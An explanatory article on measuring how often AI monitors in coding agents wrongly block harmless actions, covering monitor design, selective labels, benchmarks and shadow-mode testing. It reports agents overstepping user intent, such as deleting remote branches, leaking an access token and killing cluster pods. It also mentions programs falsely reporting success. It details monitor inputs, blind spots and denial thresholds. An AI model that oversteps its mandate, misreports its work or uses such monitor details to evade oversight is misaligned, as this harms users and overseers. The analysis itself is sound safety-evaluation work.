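# Estimating the false-positive rate of AI monitors that block actions

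## Why blocking an action hides whether the block was right

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files, fetching web pages and sending messages. Some of these actions can delete data or leak secrets. One safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action, but users nearly always agree. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many users click without reading.

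Some companies have therefore put a monitor in the user's place. A monitor is a second program, usually also a language model, that checks a proposed action before it runs and allows or blocks it. It can mistakenly allow a harmful action or block a harmless one. The second mistake is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks. This rate matters to anyone who runs agents under a monitor, because each false positive wastes time and users who tire of interruptions look for ways around them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users of OpenAI's coding agent who escaped its approval requests by switching to a mode in which the software enforces no restrictions.

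The false-positive rate is hard to estimate because a blocked action never runs, so no one can observe whether it would have done harm.

### Two monitors in use

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can run under a monitor. The setting is called auto mode in Claude Code, where it is now the default for interactive terminal sessions, and Auto-review in Codex.

Neither monitor checks every action. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the fixed rules in the user's settings, which can allow an action, refuse it or require the user's approval. It then lets through most actions that only read, and most edits to files inside the project folder. The monitor checks the rest, apart from a few special cases, such as a command to delete the whole disk, which Claude Code handles separately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto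 mode* lists the actions the monitor checks: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, launches of helper agents, and file operations outside the project. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that approves every Python command. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the monitor.

Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that confines the agent to certain folders and, by default, cuts it off from the network. Actions that can run inside the sandbox run without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the monitor as a replacement for the person who would otherwise approve each request to act outside the sandbox, such as a network connection that the sandbox refuses, an edit outside the permitted folders, or a command that needs wider permissions. In an illustrative snapshot that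 Trębacz and colleagues give from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied 7.

Those seven denials are about 1% of the actions that the monitor checked and 0.07% of everything the agent did, so confusing the two rates produces a fourteenfold error. The first rate is the useful one for judging a monitor, since it covers only the actions that reach the monitor for a decision. Cursor, a third coding tool, reports that its monitor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, but rates from different products are not directly comparable because each product sends its monitor a different mix of actions.

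The two monitors also work from different evidence. Auto mode's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's own commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action, and the results of earlier commands, which could contain hostile text. As a result, when the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up, a limitation Anthropic accepts. By default, the monitor also treats everything beyond the current code repository and its configured remote copies as external. Until an administrator lists the company's other repositories as trusted, the monitor may therefore block an agent from pushing code to them, and Anthropic counts such blocks among the most common false positives. The Codex monitor also sees relevant command results and can look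 up missing context through read-only checks, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

Work normally continues after a denial. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block, which in most sessions is only the name of the rule the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". Anthropic adds an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. Codex passes on the monitor's rationale with a more explicit instruction. The agent must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution, and may continue only with a materially safer alternative. If it has none, it must stop and ask the user. After the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent switched to a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask three times.

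Those four recoveries show that the blocks did little to disrupt the work, but not whether the blocks were right. An agent can find another route after a mistaken block just as well as after a correct one, and its success with the second route doesn't show what the first would have done.

Both products interrupt an agent that is blocked repeatedly. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user; auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. When no user is present, Claude Code used to end the run at that threshold, but according to Anthropic's current documentation it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Codex aborts the agent's current turn (the work that follows one user message) after 3 consecutive denials or 10 denials within the last 50 reviews of that turn. Any review that doesn't end in a denial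 resets the consecutive count to zero.

A raw count of stopped actions can mix the monitor's verdicts with technical failures. If the monitor's reply never arrives or the software can't parse it, Claude Code refuses the action anyway, and it leaves some of these refusals out of the list of recent denials that it shows the user. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is dangerous.

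A few blocked actions do eventually run. A Claude Code user can open the list of recent denials and mark one for retry. A Codex user can approve one exact action for one retry, but the monitor reviews it again, with the user's approval visible to it, and may still refuse. These retries produce outcomes for actions that the monitor once blocked, but they are a poor sample of blocks in general because users pick actions they already believe to be harmless. Claude Code's auto mode also has "hard deny" rules, which cover sending company data to outside parties. User approval can't override these rules, so to run such an action the user has to leave auto mode or type the command personally.

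### The four kinds of checked action

Every action the monitor checks is either harmless or harmful, based on what it does or would do if it ran, and the monitor either allows or blocks it. This gives four cells, each with a letter for the number of actions in it.

| | Harmless | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | a | b | a + b |
| **Blocked** | c (false positives) | d | c + d |

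People can fill in the allowed row as the consequences of actions come to light. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Somebody could log the deletion because the branches were gone. People may notice a deletion the same afternoon, but they may not notice a leaked token until a stranger uses it, and some leaks are never discovered. At any given date, b is therefore only the harm that people have found so far, and a includes some harmful actions that nobody has noticed.

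For the blocked row, the log records only the sum c + d. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. One was an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster), with queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs in the middle of training jobs. Few engineers would dispute that block, but the only evidence for it is the text of the commands and what a reader knows about the cluster, because no training run was ruined. Most blocks are less dramatic. When an agent tries to push code to an unfamiliar repository, the harm depends on who can read that repository and what the code contains, and the block stops the push before either matters.

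The usual measures of a monitor's quality are all ratios of these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Can the operator compute it from the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate: blocked actions among all checked actions | (c + d) / (a + b + c + d) | Yes |
| Harm rate among allowed actions | b / (a + b) | Yes, once the harm has surfaced |
| False-positive rate: blocked actions among harmless ones | c / (a + c) | No, needs c |
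| Share of blocks that are wrong | c / (c + d) | No, needs c |
| Precision: harmful actions among blocked ones | d / (c + d) | No, needs d |
| Recall: blocked actions among harmful ones | d / (b + d) | No, needs d |

Anthropic defines the false-positive rate the same way, as the fraction of benign actions that the monitor blocks, and reports a rate of 0.4% for auto mode. It also reports a false-negative rate, the fraction of dangerous actions that the monitor lets through, which equals one minus recall. Precision equals one minus the share of blocks that are wrong.

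Four of the six measures depend on a cell missing from the log. But the operator knows the sum c + d, so finding c also gives d. The operator therefore needs only one more number, the count of harmless actions among the blocked ones, to calculate every measure in the table.

The block rate is the easiest rate to compute, and people readily use it in place of the others. Trębacz and colleagues measure Auto-review's usability by its approval rate, which is one minus the block rate. This is a fair measure of how often the monitor stops the agent, but it can't distinguish a monitor that denies 1% of actions because 1% are dangerous from one that denies 1% for no good reason. Anthropic, by contrast, treats blocks as a sign of protection. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial, and Anthropic's announcement calls this "evidence it's doing real work without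 slowing legitimate tasks". The figure would still have been about 10% if every one of those denials had been a mistake.

### Selective labels

Statisticians encountered this problem well before anyone built AI agents. They call it selective labels, meaning that the decision under evaluation determines which outcomes anyone sees. The standard example is bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial or waits in jail, based partly on a prediction of whether the defendant would return to court if released. The court later learns whether released defendants return, but it never learns whether detained defendants would have, because a person in custody cannot skip a hearing.

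A judge's false-positive rate at bail hearings is how often the judge jails defendants who would have returned to court. Court records can't show which defendants those were, because a jailed defendant never gets the chance to return or flee. A monitor that blocks an action is like a judge who jails a defendant. The blocked action never runs, so the incident log shows no harm from it, whether or not it would have been harmful.

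In both settings, whether an outcome is missing is related to what it would have been. A judge detains the defendants who seem likely to flee, so the released defendants don't represent the whole group. If a clerk had instead lost a tenth of the court files at random, the remaining files would still be representative, and an analyst could ignore the loss. The judge may also have relied on things that aren't in the file, such as a defendant's manner in the courtroom or a remark by a relative. Two defendants with identical paperwork can then differ in their real chance of returning, so the released one's outcome is a poor guide to what the detained one would have done.

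The better a monitor is at selecting which actions to block, the less the blocked actions resemble the allowed ones. If it decided by coin toss, the allowed actions would be representative of the blocked ones.

Courts have one advantage because many judges hear similar cases and some are more lenient than others. A method called contraction uses the defendants the most lenient judge released to evaluate a predictive algorithm that would release fewer of them. A company with a single monitor can't do this because it has no cases from a more lenient monitor.

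### An invented deployment with a known answer

An estimate of the false-positive rate in a real deployment is hard to check because the true rate is unknown. In an invented deployment, the true rate can be known because the author decides what every blocked action would have done. In this example, a company's agents send 100,000 actions to a monitor each month. The monitor allows 99,000 and blocks 1,000, and 50 of the allowed actions later turn out to have been harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that all 1,000 blocks carry a real verdict, that no user retries a blocked action, and that no other allowed actions were harmful.

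That is all the company knows. In fact, 800 of the 1,000 blocked actions were harmless and 200 were harmful.

| | Harmless | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | 98,950 | 50 | 99,000 |
| **Blocked** | 800 (hidden) | 200 (hidden) | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 99,750 (hidden) | 250 (hidden) | 100,000 |

The true false-positive rate is 800 / 99,750, or 0.80%. Any method for estimating this rate from the company's visible figures should give a result near 0.80%.

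The same 800 mistakes make up 80% of all blocks. The false-positive rate is much lower because it divides the mistakes by nearly a hundred thousand harmless actions, while the share of wrong blocks divides them by one thousand blocks. When harmful actions are rare, as they are in this company, a monitor can allow more than 99% of harmless actions and still be wrong four out of five times when it blocks one. The false-positive rate measures how much ordinary work the monitor disrupts, but an engineer deciding whether to take a block seriously needs to know the share of blocks that are wrong.

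Recall is 200 / 250, or 80%. This equals the share of wrong blocks only because of the numbers chosen.

Late discoveries of harm among the allowed actions would affect recall much more than the false-positive rate. If 20 more of these actions proved harmful some months on, recall would fall from 80% to 74%, because the number of harmful actions would rise from 250 to 270. The false-positive rate would stay at 0.80%, because the number of harmless actions would only fall from 99,750 to 99,730. Nearly all of the difficulty in estimating the false-positive rate comes from the blocked actions.

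### What goes wrong with the allowed cases alone

The company can't get meaningful error rates by dropping the 1,000 blocked actions, which have no outcomes, and using only the 99,000 that the monitor allowed. The monitor blocked none of the 98,950 harmless actions in that set, so its false-positive rate comes out at zero. It also blocked none of the 50 harmful ones, so its recall is zero too. Any monitor would get the same figures, because the company has excluded every blocked action from the data.

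The company can make a less obvious version of this mistake when it evaluates a replacement monitor. Suppose a revised monitor would block the same 1,000 actions as the old one, plus 100 of the harmless actions that the old one allowed. The company runs it on the 99,000 actions with known outcomes and finds 100 false positives among 98,950 harmless actions, a rate of 0.10%. Including the harmless actions among the 1,000 blocks, the true rate is 900 / 99,750, or 0.90%, nine times as high. The test set is too easy because the old monitor had already removed the harmless actions that look dangerous, such as the push to an unlisted company repository, and a similar monitor is most likely to err on those actions.

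The company might instead keep the blocked actions and assume they were harmful at the same rate as the allowed ones, about 0.05%. The 1,000 blocked actions would then include an estimated 0.5 harmful ones, so nearly every block would look like a mistake, and the monitor would appear to catch about 1% of harmful actions when it really catches 80%. The estimate matches the 1% block rate because it treats the monitor as if it chose its blocks at random, and blocking a random 1% of actions stops about 1% of the harmful ones.

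A larger sample does not fix this. After a year, the company has records of 1.2 million checked actions and can estimate the harm rate among allowed actions quite precisely, but it has not seen the outcome of any of the 12,000 blocked actions.

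## Deciding what counts as a wrongly blocked action

To count wrong blocks, the operator must first define them. In the invented deployment, a block is wrong if the action would have done no harm. Published evaluations of monitors often use a different test, such as whether the user had authorised the action or whether a written policy permitted it. These tests can produce different results for the same block, so two people evaluating the same monitor on the same log can report different false-positive rates.

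### One deletion under three definitions

A case from Anthropic's internal log shows how the tests can disagree. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared remote copy, or both. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete them. According to Anthropic, auto mode would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

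Whether that block would be wrong depends on details that Anthropic doesn't give. Three invented versions of the story supply them.

| Invented details | Harm definition | Authorisation definition | Policy definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remote branches held nothing anyone needed. The user meant only local branches. Company policy lets agents delete finished branches. | Wrong block | Right block | Wrong block |
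| One branch held the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work. The user had asked the agent to delete every remote branch older than 90 days. Policy lets agents delete whatever the user specifies. | Right block | Wrong block | Wrong block |
| The remote branches held nothing anyone needed. The user had listed them by name. Policy forbids agents to delete anything on the remote copy. | Wrong block | Wrong block | Right block |

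The harm definition reflects the loss a false positive causes, which is harmless work left undone. But it doesn't separate actions that were authorized from those that were harmless only by luck. If the user meant only the local branches, the agent overstepped and many operators would want it blocked, but the block still counts as a mistake because nothing bad would have followed.

The operator also has to decide how much damage counts as harm. The software company WorkOS points out that people can recover a deleted remote branch from git's log or from a colleague's copy of the repository. Companies might disagree about whether a deletion that takes ten minutes to undo is harmful. A severity scale makes the cut-off explicit. When Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file was a 0, deleting rows from a production database a 7, and leaking a company's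 entire source code a 10. If an operator raises the cut-off for harm from 3 to 7, every blocked action scored between them becomes a false positive.

The authorisation definition compares the action with what the user asked for. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. Each request comes with a list of the targets that the agent may change, and an action is authorised if it changes only those targets. But users sometimes authorise destructive actions, so a monitor that prevents real damage can score badly under this definition.

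Monitors in use weigh authorisation against risk. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the Codex monitor can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this monitor's authorisation and risk ratings in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one test, the monitor gave 76 actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. A test based on authorisation alone would therefore penalise the monitor for applying its own criteria.

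The policy definition compares the action with written rules, so its results depend on how good the rules are. When auto mode blocks a push to a company repository that isn't on the trusted list, the block follows the policy, even though Anthropic counts it as a false positive. Once the company lists the repository, the same block would be wrong under the policy definition, although the push is as harmless as before. The results also depend on checking the policy's exceptions. Auto mode's defaults include more than twenty block rules and a few exceptions, one of which lets the agent install packages that the project already declares. A reviewer who checked only the block rules would wrongly count a blocked installation of such a package as correct.

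### What the record can settle

Only the harm definition depends on an outcome that the block prevents. A reviewer applies the authorisation definition by comparing the command with the user's messages, and the policy definition by comparing it with the policy. The command, messages and policy are all available whether or not the command ran, so in principle a reviewer could classify all 1,000 blocks in the invented deployment under either of these two definitions without running any of the commands.

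Users often don't state the limits on what an agent may do. Ji and colleagues regard the AmPermBench labels as objective because each label follows mechanically from the ticket number, the owner and the environment. Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and examined 143 proposed actions that the benchmark classes as out of scope. For 132 of them, the rule that excluded the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the benchmark allows the agent to delete only the user's own.

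Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and resubmitted the same recorded actions to the same monitors. The share of authorised actions that the monitors blocked fell from 42% to 2% in Claude Code, from 10% to 3% in Codex, and from 29% to 2% in Qwen Code, though the Codex change could be chance (p = 0.057). The added sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions often aren't. An operator who adopts the authorisation definition has to decide whether unwritten limits count.

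Under the harm definition, a blocked action's outcome can be missing in either of two ways, which Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) distinguish in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. The label may exist for every case but stay hidden for rejected ones, or it may exist only for cases that are accepted.

When a monitor blocks the deletion of a branch, any unmerged work on the branch may be hidden, but someone could check for it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, the command `make clean && make`, which runs instructions from a project file. In one workspace it deletes only build output, and in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history. Its effect depends on files already on the disk, so running it in a copy of the workspace would reveal the outcome.

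Wu and colleagues used this idea to build test cases designed so that any block is wrong. They paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but a harmless version of the tool the command runs. A monitor that read the full conversation blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% when it also saw a report of what the command had done in an isolated copy.

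Other blocked actions have no defined outcome. Suppose the monitor stops an agent from posting an internal script on a public website. The harm would have depended on whether a stranger found the page before somebody took it down, and that has no definite answer because the page never existed. Running the command in an isolated copy of the system wouldn't settle it. Wu and colleagues note a similar limit for tools whose effects depend on time or chance, since one run may differ from the next.

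When an outcome is undefined, the operator can substitute a question that has a definite answer. For example, it could count any publication of a confidential file as harmful, whether or not anyone would have read it. This makes the label checkable but overstates the harm. Alternatively, the operator can work with probabilities. If ten blocked uploads each had a 30% chance of doing harm, they contribute seven expected false positives, although the operator can't tell which uploads those are. The invented deployment avoids the problem because each of its 1,000 blocked actions has a definite outcome.

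### Which actions to divide by

Trębacz and colleagues report two approval rates for Codex's monitor, 99.1% and 99.93%. OpenAI's illustrative snapshot shows that the rates differ almost entirely because they use different denominators.

| Actions counted | Number | Denied | Share denied | Reported approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the monitor checked | 720 | 7 | 0.97% | 99.1% |
| All actions by the agent | 10,000 | 7 | 0.07% | 99.93% |

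The higher rate counts the 9,280 actions that stayed in the sandbox as approvals, although the monitor never checked them. Changing the sandbox can therefore change both rates even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI advises users whose monitor reviews too many mundane actions to widen the sandbox's boundaries first. If this halved the number of checked actions to 360 and the monitor still denied the same 7, the share denied among checked actions would double to 1.9%, while the share among all actions would stay at 0.07%.

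Neither approval rate converts directly into a false-positive rate. Trębacz and colleagues measured the acceptance rate on requests that users had approved. If a user's click counts as authorisation, the 0.9% of requests that were not accepted is roughly the false-positive rate under the authorisation definition. It would also be the rate under the harm definition only if everything those users approved was harmless, which is doubtful when people approve nearly every prompt.

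The choice of denominator also affects the best-known result from AmPermBench. Ji and colleagues report that auto mode blocked 22 of 111 authorised actions, a false-positive rate of 19.8%. That rate describes auto mode as a whole, because 42 of the 111 actions were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the monitor. The monitor checked only the other 69 and blocked 22 of them, so its own false-positive rate was 31.9%.

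Even careful authors can mix up denominators. Ji and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 29.5% for the tasks that involve restarting services, but their counts show 13 blocks among 40 authorised actions, which is 32.5%. The printed figure matches 13 divided by all 44 actions in those tasks, including the unauthorised ones.

### Rules, actions and sessions

Some monitors check each action against several rules, any one of which can block it. The error rate per rule is then much lower than the error rate per action. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) measured both for 22 decision models, which return a probability for each question without generating text, and two general language models. Each model judged invented agent actions against 23 rules on matters such as permanent deletion and reading credentials. An action counted as interrupted if the model gave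 any rule a probability of at least 0.5.

With one-sentence rules, the eight leading models had false-positive rates of 1.2–2.7% per rule. But they interrupted 12–32% of the 252 actions that broke none of the 23 rules. The policy sets a response for each rule, so some of these interruptions would be questions to the user instead of blocks.

The per-rule rate isn't enough to calculate the per-action rate. If each of the 23 rules misfired independently with probability p, the chance of at least one misfire would be 1 − (1 − p)²³. For p = 2.7%, that chance is 47%, but OpenAI's model, with that per-rule rate, interrupted only 21.8% of harmless actions. One likely reason is that several rules tend to misfire on the same action. Another is that the per-rule rate also covers actions that break some other rule, and these may be harder to judge.

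The gap between the two rates also varies by model. TypeSafe's Jev 1.13 had a lower per-rule rate than OpenAI's model (2.33%) but interrupted more harmless actions (31.7%), so a company choosing between them by per-rule rate would have picked the one that interrupts more harmless work. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to the rules, the newer Jev 1.14's per-rule rate fell to a third, from 2.49% to 0.83%, while its interruptions fell to less than a sixth, from 77 actions to 12. Beno recommends measuring interruptions per action. The study's actions are synthetic, so its percentages don't predict how often a real user would be interrupted.

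Estimating the false-positive rate also requires a rule for what counts as one action. Auto mode's monitor treats a chain of commands joined by `&&` as a single action, so an agent that runs five commands can add five checked actions to the log, or only one if it joins them on one line. Retries can also inflate the counts. In the service-restart tasks, Ji and colleagues found that the agent retried blocked commands one at a time, which increased both the number of actions and the number of false positives.

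Gusto's figure of about 10% is per session, a much larger unit. If blocks were independent, a block rate of 1% per action would produce that figure in sessions with about ten checked actions, and a rate of 0.1% would produce it in sessions with about 105. Session lengths vary widely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes one engineer whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and another who works in twenty-minute bursts.

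In the invented deployment, the false-positive rate is 0.80% per action. If mistakes are independent, about a third of sessions with 50 harmless checked actions would include at least one false positive. Whether it is more useful to count actions or sessions depends on the consequences of a mistake. According to Anthropic, a false positive in auto mode leads to a single retry, which favours counting actions. If one wrong block can stall an overnight run, the share of affected sessions matters more.

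### How the traffic changes the rate

A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on the actions it checks. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.4% for auto mode on its employees' ordinary traffic, while AmPermBench reports 31.9% for the actions the monitor checked. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and warn against applying their results to production use. They made the requests deliberately ambiguous and placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. For example, one job in a list might belong to the user and the next to a colleague.

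The false-positive rate varied even within the benchmark. Auto mode blocked 6 of 65 authorised actions (9.2%) in low-impact settings, such as a development queue, and 16 of 46 (34.8%) in high-impact settings, such as production. At those rates, a company with 90% of its authorised actions in low-impact settings would have a false-positive rate of about 12%. If those actions were instead split evenly between the two settings, the rate would rise to 22% with the same monitor and policy. These percentages include file edits that bypass the monitor. They are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 49% for high-impact settings.

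Yang and colleagues compared newer versions of the products on two sets of tasks. The second came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday banking and messaging tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains hostile instructions.

| Product | Authorised actions blocked, AmPermBench | Authorised actions blocked, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 37% (19 of 52) | 12% |
| Codex | 10% (12 of 116) | 0.7% |
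| Qwen Code | 31% (15 of 49) | 13% |

All three monitors blocked a smaller share of authorised actions on AgentDojo, and the Codex monitor's rate was about fourteen times lower. The table is less useful for comparing products because each monitor judged the actions of its own agent. Given the same requests, the Codex agent proposed more than twice as many authorised actions as the Claude Code agent. Yang and colleagues also set Codex to require approval for state-changing commands inside its sandbox, which normally run without review.

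### Choices to fix before measuring

An operator who makes these choices after seeing the results may come to favour whichever version gives the best figure. Yang and colleagues wrote their scope statements before inspecting any results, and Beno set the 0.5 threshold before running the models. A company can likewise write a one-page specification before it sees any results. For the invented deployment, the specification might contain these entries.

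| Choice | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Definition | A block is wrong if the action, run at that moment, would have done no harm. |
| Threshold for harm | Harm means damage that takes more than an hour to repair, or any confidential data leaving the company, whether or not anyone reads it. |
| Waiting period | An allowed action counts as harmless if no harm has surfaced after three months. |
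| Unit | One decision by the monitor is one action. A chain of commands submitted together counts once. |
| Retries | A repeat of the same blocked command in the same session doesn't count again. |
| Denominator | All harmless actions that the monitor checked, excluding those that fixed rules allowed. |
| Technical failures | Timeouts, refusals and unreadable replies go in a separate count. |
| Traffic and version | All checked actions in one calendar month, under one version of the monitor and one version of the policy. |

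Whether technical failures count as wrong blocks can greatly change the estimated rate. Yang and colleagues sent Claude Code's recorded checks to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to answer any of the 197 that reached the monitor's second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the number of authorised AgentDojo actions it blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Users would have 60% of these actions blocked, but the increase comes from the refusals, not from the model's judgement of the actions.

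The company can also ask reviewers to note whether the user had authorised each blocked action and whether the policy permitted it. If managers later prefer one of these criteria, they can recalculate the false-positive rate without reviewing the blocks again.

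## Measuring before the monitor is allowed to block

Operators can count a monitor's false positives directly if the actions it flags still run, because they can then see what each action did. They can give the monitor a log of past actions, or run it in shadow mode, where it checks live traffic and records its verdicts but blocks nothing. Neither method requires guessing what a blocked action would have done, but both depend on actions having run, including harmful ones.

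### Scoring actions that have already run

If a company's agents have worked for a while without a monitor, or with a user approving each action, the company can use the monitor to score the log of their actions. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of the logged actions that the monitor would have checked, leaving out those that fixed rules would have allowed.
2. Rebuild the input that the monitor would have received just before each action.
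3. Run the monitor on each input and store the verdict.
4. Find out whether each flagged action did harm, and check a random sample of the unflagged ones with the same care.
5. Divide the number of harmless actions flagged by the number of harmless actions in the sample.

The main technical risk in replaying past conversations is giving the monitor different input from what it would have seen at the time. If the rebuilt conversation includes the user's next message, such as a complaint that the agent deleted the wrong branches, the monitor has evidence it could not have had when the agent acted. Replay is harder for a monitor that looks up missing context, as the Codex monitor can, because the files it would have read may have changed since.

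The log may also be incomplete. If users had to approve each action, the ones they refused never ran, and their outcomes are unknown. OpenAI's acceptance rate for Auto-review has this gap because it covers only requests that users had approved.

Anthropic tested auto mode's monitor on 10,000 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) that its employees' agents had made, and on two sets of dangerous actions. The monitor first applies a fast filter, which is instructed to err towards blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. If the filter flags an action, the monitor checks the action again with step-by-step reasoning, and blocks it only if the second check also flags it.

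| Actions tested | Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from employees' sessions | Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 0.4% estimate is much more precise than the 17% estimate. It corresponds to about 40 of the 10,000 calls, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% corresponds to 9 of 52 actions, with an interval of 9% to 30%.

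A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't say in its post how it established that the 10,000 calls were harmless. If it assumed so because they came from ordinary work, 0.4% is the share of all calls flagged, including any that the monitor was right to flag. If 10 of the 40 flagged calls were dangerous, the false-positive rate would be 0.3%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the sample includes calls that auto mode allows without running the monitor, such as edits inside the project folder. If half of the calls were like this, the rate among the calls the monitor checked would be 0.8%.

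These figures also aren't enough to calculate what share of auto mode's blocks are wrong. That share depends on how common overeager actions are, and Anthropic collected the 52 examples separately, from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Suppose 20 of 10,000 checked actions were dangerous. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 83% would block about 17 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so 71% of its blocks would be wrong. If 100 of the 10,000 were dangerous, the share would be 32%.

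Benchmarks avoid the labelling problem because their designers decide which tasks are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an offline replay of the AgentDojo benchmark in which generic monitoring rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. But scripted tasks may not resemble a company's own traffic. The 29.3% is also a share of whole runs, so it isn't comparable with a rate per call.

### Running the monitor on live traffic

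In shadow mode, the software sends each proposed action to the monitor, stores the verdict, and lets the action run even if the monitor flags it. Neither the agent nor the user sees the flags. Because the monitor receives real inputs under real load, the operator doesn't have to reconstruct those inputs and can measure how often the monitor times out.

Intrusion-prevention systems, which drop network traffic that looks like an attack, offer a similar mode. IBM's *About the block response* describes an "Inline Simulation" setting that raises alerts but lets the traffic pass. The security company Trend Micro recommends starting new rules in a Detect mode, where a log entry such as "Detect Only: Reset" means the system would have reset the connection. Live traffic can expose mistakes that a laboratory test misses. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, a review of two such products, reports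 no false positives on a test network with manufactured traffic, but many on a live network until the reviewers tuned the devices. An ordinary chat program caused some of them.

Hospitals call the same procedure a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. In the original test, the model wrongly flagged 31% of unobstructed kidneys. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, it flagged all 387 unobstructed kidneys. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the model could again distinguish obstructed kidneys from unobstructed ones. After retraining, its false-positive rate in a second silent trial was 46–48%, depending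 on the version. An agent monitor could fail in a similar way if an update changed how the agent's commands appear in the monitor's input.

A separate team recorded the predictions in this trial, and the clinicians never saw them. This protected the outcome data, since the label was whether the child eventually had surgery, and a surgeon who saw a prediction might have operated because of it. Shadow flags must also be hidden from users, because a user who sees one may stop the agent, and the action then has no outcome to observe.

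### What to record

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks messages to and from customer-facing agents. For each message, the system records the decision, the agent, the policy version, the delay and the final outcome. A monitor that checks actions needs to record more than this.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The exact action and everything the monitor read | Reviewers can see the same evidence, and the company can replay it through later versions |
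| The verdict, with any score and the rule that matched | Scores let the company calculate the error rates at other thresholds |
| Versions of the monitor, the policy and the agent | A change in any of them can change the rate |
| Timeouts, refusals and unreadable replies | These would stop actions in a blocking monitor, but they aren't judgements |
| The session and task | The company can identify repeats and count affected sessions |
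| Any other safeguard that stopped the action | The action has no outcome |
| The state of the affected files or systems beforehand | Reviewers can see what the action changed |
| Incidents later traced to the action | The company can correct a provisional label |

A monitor can reject more prompts for technical reasons than it blocks by misjudging them. Uber's system rejects 2.1% of production prompts because they exceed its length limit, while Pal and colleagues put its rate of false blocks below 1%.

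Stored transcripts may contain secrets, so Uber keeps only a sample of the content, minimises or redacts it, restricts access and deletes it after a set period. That period has to be longer than the time harm takes to appear. If a company deletes transcripts after 30 days, its reviewers can't examine a flagged action whose consequences appear after 60 days.

### How long to wait for harm

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a study of one continuously running system of language-model agents, gives some evidence on how long problems stay hidden. People took between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier failures, but a later one went unnoticed for about five months while two programs discarded the content they were supposed to save and reported success each time. These were software faults, not dangerous actions, but harmful actions can stay hidden in the same way. The three-month wait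 in the invented company's specification would have been long enough to notice the earlier failures but not the five-month one.

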